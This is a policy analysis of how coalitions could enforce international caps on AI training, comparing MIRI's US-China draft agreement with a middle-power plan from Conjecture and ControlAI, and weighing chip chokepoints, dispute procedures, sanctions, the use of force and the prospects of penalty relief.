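When one state holds a chokepoint, its decision matters far more than any other state's. Suppose that state could raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points but would lose its largest market, at a cost of 10. The higher chance of success would be worth only 3 to it, so it would refuse. The same increase would be worth 57 in total to the other 19 states. They could cover the first state's shortfall of 7 for less than 0.4 each, but they would have to agree on who pays.

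Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States can't substantially slow China without the countries that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment, and that it should offset the uneven costs they bear. Japan restricted equipment exports in 2023 at Washington's urging, although some in Tokyo feared provoking Beijing and hurting companies that depend on Chinese customers.

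The Western allies ran a coalition like this, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that its list of controls kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. In 1982, for example, the United States forbade European companies to supply American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and the United States dropped the ban within five months. The paper judges that conditions for cooperation were better under CoCom than they are today, and that China is a more adept target than the Soviet Union was.

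### A coalition led by the United States and China

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies on the two strongest states to do most of the enforcement. This is a sensible answer to free riding. In the example above, any state that lost more than 50 from a violation would join the embargo whatever the others did, and the draft assumes that the United States and China would both see superintelligence as a threat of that size.

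The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Within 120 days, every country in the agreement would have to place all clusters larger than 16 H100s in declared, monitored facilities.

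States outside the agreement would get almost no chips, because members would by default refuse to sell to them. Members could buy chips and keep running existing AI models under supervision. The rules for chipmaking equipment would be stricter, with even sales between members needing the Council's approval. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave.

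In an essay on states that stay out of an agreement, MIRI describes the problem of free riding on monitoring. Monitoring costs the most at the start, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work, and the cost is hardest on small countries. MIRI expects the United States and China to bear much of this early cost. Countries that join later would find the system already running and could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes. Those that stay out would face import bans on their AI services, and their existing chips would gradually wear out.

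The draft sets a fast clock for disputes. This is how it would run if one member accused another:

| Step | Time limit or condition | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| A member raises a concern | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, clarification in 5 days | Nobody |
| The Council orders a challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours; at most 20 a year in one country | The United States or China |
| The Council finds a violation and requires more monitoring, the surrender of chips, or sanctions | None | The United States or China |
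| Members impose their own sanctions, asset restrictions or visa bans | None | Nobody |
| A member sabotages, seizes or destroys AI hardware | Credible evidence; normally only after milder steps | Nobody beforehand; the Council reviews it afterwards |

When the suspect is a small country, enforcers can take each step of this ladder in order. If the suspect were the United States or China, it could veto both the inspection and the finding against it, the steps meant to settle the facts before anyone retaliates. The accuser would then go straight from a five-day exchange of letters to its own sanctions or an attack. The Council's later review would not restrain the attacker, which could veto any finding that it had gone too far.

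Scher and colleagues partly anticipate this. Both countries would run their own verification, using their intelligence agencies, and the agreement's technical body would have to give both everything it learned. Each would therefore have good evidence about the other but would struggle to convince third countries whose help it wanted with sanctions.

A state that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its chip clusters and other assets that could contribute to superintelligence. If it then raced to build superintelligence, members could still act against it. These terms remove the route North Korea used to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they also make joining riskier, because a government that feared its rival might cheat would be promising to disarm before it could leave. A major power that had already decided to race would have no reason to give up its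 clusters first, so the terms would mainly bind states that intended to comply.

### A coalition without the superpowers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, sets out a plan for the case where neither the United States nor China wants an agreement. Their argument starts from the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power that can't compete in the race may ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. They think this is a bad bet, because the winner could later do as it liked and the race itself might end in human extinction.

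Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of their AI services. They would also agree on red lines for AI research and attach a penalty to each. As a country crossed more of them, the members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence against research they considered equivalent to an armed attack.

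All members would escalate at the same moment, so a target could not punish one without facing the rest. This is the plan's main defence against free riding and retaliation. Penalties would also depend on a country's conduct, which would avoid a problem that SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, sees in current export controls. It warns that controls aimed at particular countries undermine the legitimacy of regimes whose rules apply to everyone.

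The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. On 2024 figures, the EU and India alone would meet both thresholds, with about 21% of GDP and 23% of population. That coalition would control Dutch lithography but not Taiwanese fabrication or Korean memory. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would control far more of the chip supply chain and have about 29% of GDP, but they could not activate the agreement because they have only 9% of the world's population. A threshold based on control of the chip supply chain would fit the plan's purpose better.

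Conjecture and ControlAI expect the coalition to grow because staying out hurts a country more with each new member. Eventually, each superpower could isolate the other by joining, which might turn their race into a competition to join. The earlier climate-club calculation also had a tipping point, but only when members bought three-quarters of an outsider's exports.

The plan also depends on acting early. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the same organizations, warns that middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies. The two organizations concede that even full economic isolation might not stop a superpower once it believes superintelligence is close.

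### If China breaks the cap

Suppose an agreement like Scher and colleagues' has been in force for a year, and American intelligence finds a hidden Chinese cluster training a model above the limit. The United States raises the matter with China, which acknowledges the inquiry within 36 hours and says on the fifth day that the site does weather forecasting. The United States asks for a challenge inspection, and China withholds consent. About a week after the discovery, the United States has to decide whether to act on its own evidence.

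It could restart its own training at once, without needing anyone's help. It could also have American cloud companies suspend their Chinese customers, which takes minutes but leaves the hidden cluster running. Everything else needs other governments:

| Who acts | What it withholds | What it puts at risk | How soon it slows Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips and rented computing | Nvidia's Chinese sales; supplies of magnets | Rented computing at once; chips over more than a year |
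| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging | More than a quarter of its exports; Chinese military pressure | Over more than a year |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | About a fifth of its exports; its companies' factories in China | As stockpiles run out |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines and servicing | About a third of ASML's 2024 sales | Months for servicing; years for new machines |
| Japan | Chipmaking tools and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography needs | Sales to one of its two largest markets | Months, because photoresist spoils in storage |

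Even if all five acted in the first week, none of this would stop the hidden cluster. In the earlier stock-and-flow example, a complete cut-off took about 17 months to cut a country's compute to half of what it would otherwise have had, while a breakout in Gan's baseline takes at most 12 months. The embargo would mainly reduce what China could do after that first run, so deterrence would have to come mostly from American retraining.

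China could retaliate against the embargo within weeks, and it could choose which countries or companies to hurt. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finished in China. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. China also retaliated against South Korea for agreeing in 2016 to host an American missile-defence battery. In 2017 it stopped group tours to South Korea and closed most of the supermarkets that the Korean company Lotte ran in China, and the number of Chinese visitors to South Korea fell by almost half that year. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make a large share of their memory chips in China, have more to lose than Lotte did.

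These governments might still act. They already restrict sales to China, they depend on the United States for protection, and a Chinese lead in AI would threaten them directly. Washington could also press them with the secondary sanctions it used on foreign banks over Iran and Russia. An American-led coalition against China would therefore probably form, but it would take longer than a breakout.

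An embargo would also be a weaker threat at first, because China already can't buy EUV machines or the best chips. The draft's presumption that members may buy chips would restore the threat's force over time, with the usual drawback that the chips would help China prepare a breakout.

### If the United States breaks the cap

An American violation would more likely be open. Suppose a president announces that a rival is cheating, refuses to follow the 12-month withdrawal procedure and tells American companies to resume training. Other countries would know about the violation without inspectors, and the only uncertainty would be who would respond.

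Although TSMC now makes some of Nvidia's chips in Arizona, the United States depends on foreign factories for new chips more than China does. On paper, then, other states hold better chokepoints against Washington than against Beijing:

| Who acts | What it withholds | What it puts at risk | How soon it bites |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Magnets and other minerals; its own restraint on AI | Its sales to the United States | Factories within two months; AI research hardly at all |
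| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging | About 70% of TSMC's 2024 revenue came from North American customers; American arms | Deliveries stop in weeks; research slows over a year or more |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | More than 60% of SK Hynix's 2024 sales; the protection of 28,500 American troops | The same |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines and servicing | American parts and a large market | Months to years |
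| European Union | Its market for AI services | Tariffs; access to the best models | Company revenue within months; internal models not at all |

Suppose American compute would have doubled in a year, but all foreign chipmakers stopped deliveries to the United States on the first day. On Gan's assumption about compute and the pace of research, American laboratories would still do about 84% as much research that year as they would have without the embargo. Epoch estimates that about seven times as much new compute has gone to the United States as to China since 2022. If the American stock then stopped growing while China's doubled every year, China would need nearly three years to catch up.

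Financial markets would react long before laboratories slowed down. In a FAR.AI talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher put Nvidia's value at $4 trillion, and a credible threat to stop its supplies could erase much of that in a day. Washington has responded to such losses before. In April 2025, after a sell-off in government bonds, Trump suspended most of the new tariffs he had announced a week earlier. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland. EU governments discussed joint retaliation, share prices fell, and he dropped the threat within days. In both cases, though, he gave up tariffs, not something he considered decisive for national security.

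The states with the strongest chokepoints are also the least able to use them. Taiwan relies on American arms, and probably American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea relies on the United States against North Korea. An embargo on the United States would risk that protection to enforce a rule that China also wanted enforced. The United States could also respond with its own embargo. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, and TSMC's factories use American tools. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American export rules already reach some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology.

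Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, makes the most direct case against the middle-power plan. He credits Conjecture and ControlAI with honesty about what it would take to constrain the superpowers from outside, but says the plan requires total commitment, has no planned way out, and greatly rewards any member that defects. He considers using semiconductor leverage "economically suicidal", though he thinks governments might do it anyway if AI damaged them badly enough. He also expects American AI companies to ask their own government for help whenever a foreign rule becomes burdensome, for example if Europe tried to enforce its AI Act strictly.

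Conjecture and ControlAI would answer that escalating together spreads the harm from retaliation, and that a security guarantee means little from a country about to gain permanent dominance. Escalating together works against a tariff on every member, but less well against private offers, because Washington could promise one member better chips or firmer protection for leaving. A heavy penalty for leaving would make such offers less tempting, but it would also discourage governments from joining. The argument about security guarantees depends on whether governments believe the forecast of permanent American dominance through AI. Taiwan may find that forecast less convincing than the threat from the Chinese navy, which it can already see.

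Middle-power governments show more interest in acting together than they did a few years ago. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for it at Davos in 2026, but the Quincy Institute's *Workarounding while the international order fractures* reports that he wanted them to cooperate only where it serves their national interests. Risking the American alliance for the safety of the whole world would go well beyond that.

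That leaves China as the main enforcer against the United States. It could resume its own AI programme immediately, though that threat is weaker than the American one because China would start from behind. It could also stop mineral exports, with the effects on American industry described earlier. Middle powers could add pressure by closing their markets to American AI services, but they could not stop a year-long breakout.

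### When the remaining steps are force

The last step in both proposals is force. States would then have gone beyond withdrawing trade or matching each other's conduct, and whether the threat deterred anyone would depend on the military balance. A state that uses the earlier tools to refuse to deal with a violator can estimate what it will lose, whereas an attack on a data centre could start a war.

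Scher and colleagues reply that states have always had this option, and that similar agreements leave it unspoken. They argue that stating it makes the incentives clearer and lets the agreement limit its use. A state that attacked would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not seek territory or a change of government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Under the draft, chips would also be gathered at declared sites, partly so that others could disable them more easily.

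Those provisions could work against a country with one illegal data centre and few allies, but they are much less convincing against a nuclear power. The target would have promised not to retaliate, but it would already have broken its other promises. Concentrating chips in known places would also make every member more vulnerable to a rival acting on bad intelligence, and the United States and China would both weigh that risk before joining.

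Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that, with or without an agreement, great powers would launch cyberattacks on a rival's AI data centres, or even strike its computing and energy infrastructure, to stop it from reaching superintelligence alone. If they are right, the threat of attack would deter breakouts without a treaty, and a treaty could only make that threat more predictable. But a government planning a breakout might doubt, as Rendall and colleagues do, that a nuclear-armed rival would carry out the threat.

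MIRI points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat states that pursue dangerous technology. Both examples are discouraging. North Korea now has nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and a wider war between the United States and Iran was in stalemate in August 2026, five months after it began (Ragozzino 2026, *The Chinese Debate on the Mecca Agreement*). Unlike China, Iran has no nuclear weapons, and its economy is a small fraction the size of China's.

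Scher's best reply is that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence (one that pursues goals its builders did not intend) would kill its builder along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have little reason to break the agreement and would need less punishment to keep it. But a government that believed it could control the system would expect to gain enormously from building it. Scher notes that the AI industry is perhaps 30 times as large as the one the Montreal Protocol regulated. The draft therefore works best between governments that already share its view of the danger.

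### Whether the penalties would end

A penalty gives a violator a reason to return to compliance only if it expects that returning could end the penalty. Suppose a violator loses 30 units of value from sanctions and would lose 12 from slower AI progress if it went back to the limits. It goes back if it thinks the chance that this would end the sanctions is above 40%. If it puts the chance at 30%, it expects to recover only 9 units, less than the 12 it would lose, so it keeps the forbidden programme.

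Dividing the exchange into stages can solve this. Suppose there are four stages, each costing the violator 3 and bringing relief worth 7.5, and that a coalition which delivers the first instalment will deliver the others too. The violator then risks 3 to find out whether the coalition will deliver, and each later stage brings a net gain of 4.5. If the chance of delivery is 30%, the violator expects to gain 0.3 × (7.5 + 3 × 4.5) − 3 = 3.3, so trying is now worthwhile. This advantage disappears if the violator expects the coalition to deliver early instalments and then stop, which could happen after a change of president.

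The United States and Iran tried a version of this in a June 2026 memorandum. According to the Italian university Luiss (2026), it gave Iran waivers for oil and petrochemical exports on signature and released its frozen assets gradually as talks progressed. It left the broader lifting of sanctions to a final agreement, which a binding UN Security Council resolution would approve. Iran received some benefits before making all its concessions, but the largest reward still depended on an American promise, eight years after Washington had left the previous deal. According to Ragozzino's August account, American port restrictions and Iranian pressure on shipping were still disrupting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz.

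Scher and colleagues' draft has unusually clear rules for stopping an attack. The attack must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the relevant chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. Linking the end of an attack to chips is sensible, because inspectors can count chips but can't confirm that a country has deleted a model. However, these rules cover only sabotage, seizure and strikes, and the draft has no equivalent terms for the earlier sanctions, which states are far more likely to use.

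The middle-power plan gives a target a simpler way out. It penalizes dangerous research done outside the verification system, so a country could escape the penalties by joining that system. The coalition's members would still have to act together to lift the penalties as promised, and those whose companies had taken over the target's markets might prefer to keep them.

Relief from penalties would fail for different reasons depending on which superpower offered it. If China returned to the limits, Congress could block some of the American relief. Washington has already bargained over chip controls in trade deals, which CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes as a risk to the controls' long-term credibility. If the United States returned to the limits, China could resume mineral exports in days, but American companies would keep paying for other sources as long as China kept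 its licensing system. Beijing would then have less to offer Washington for complying the next time.
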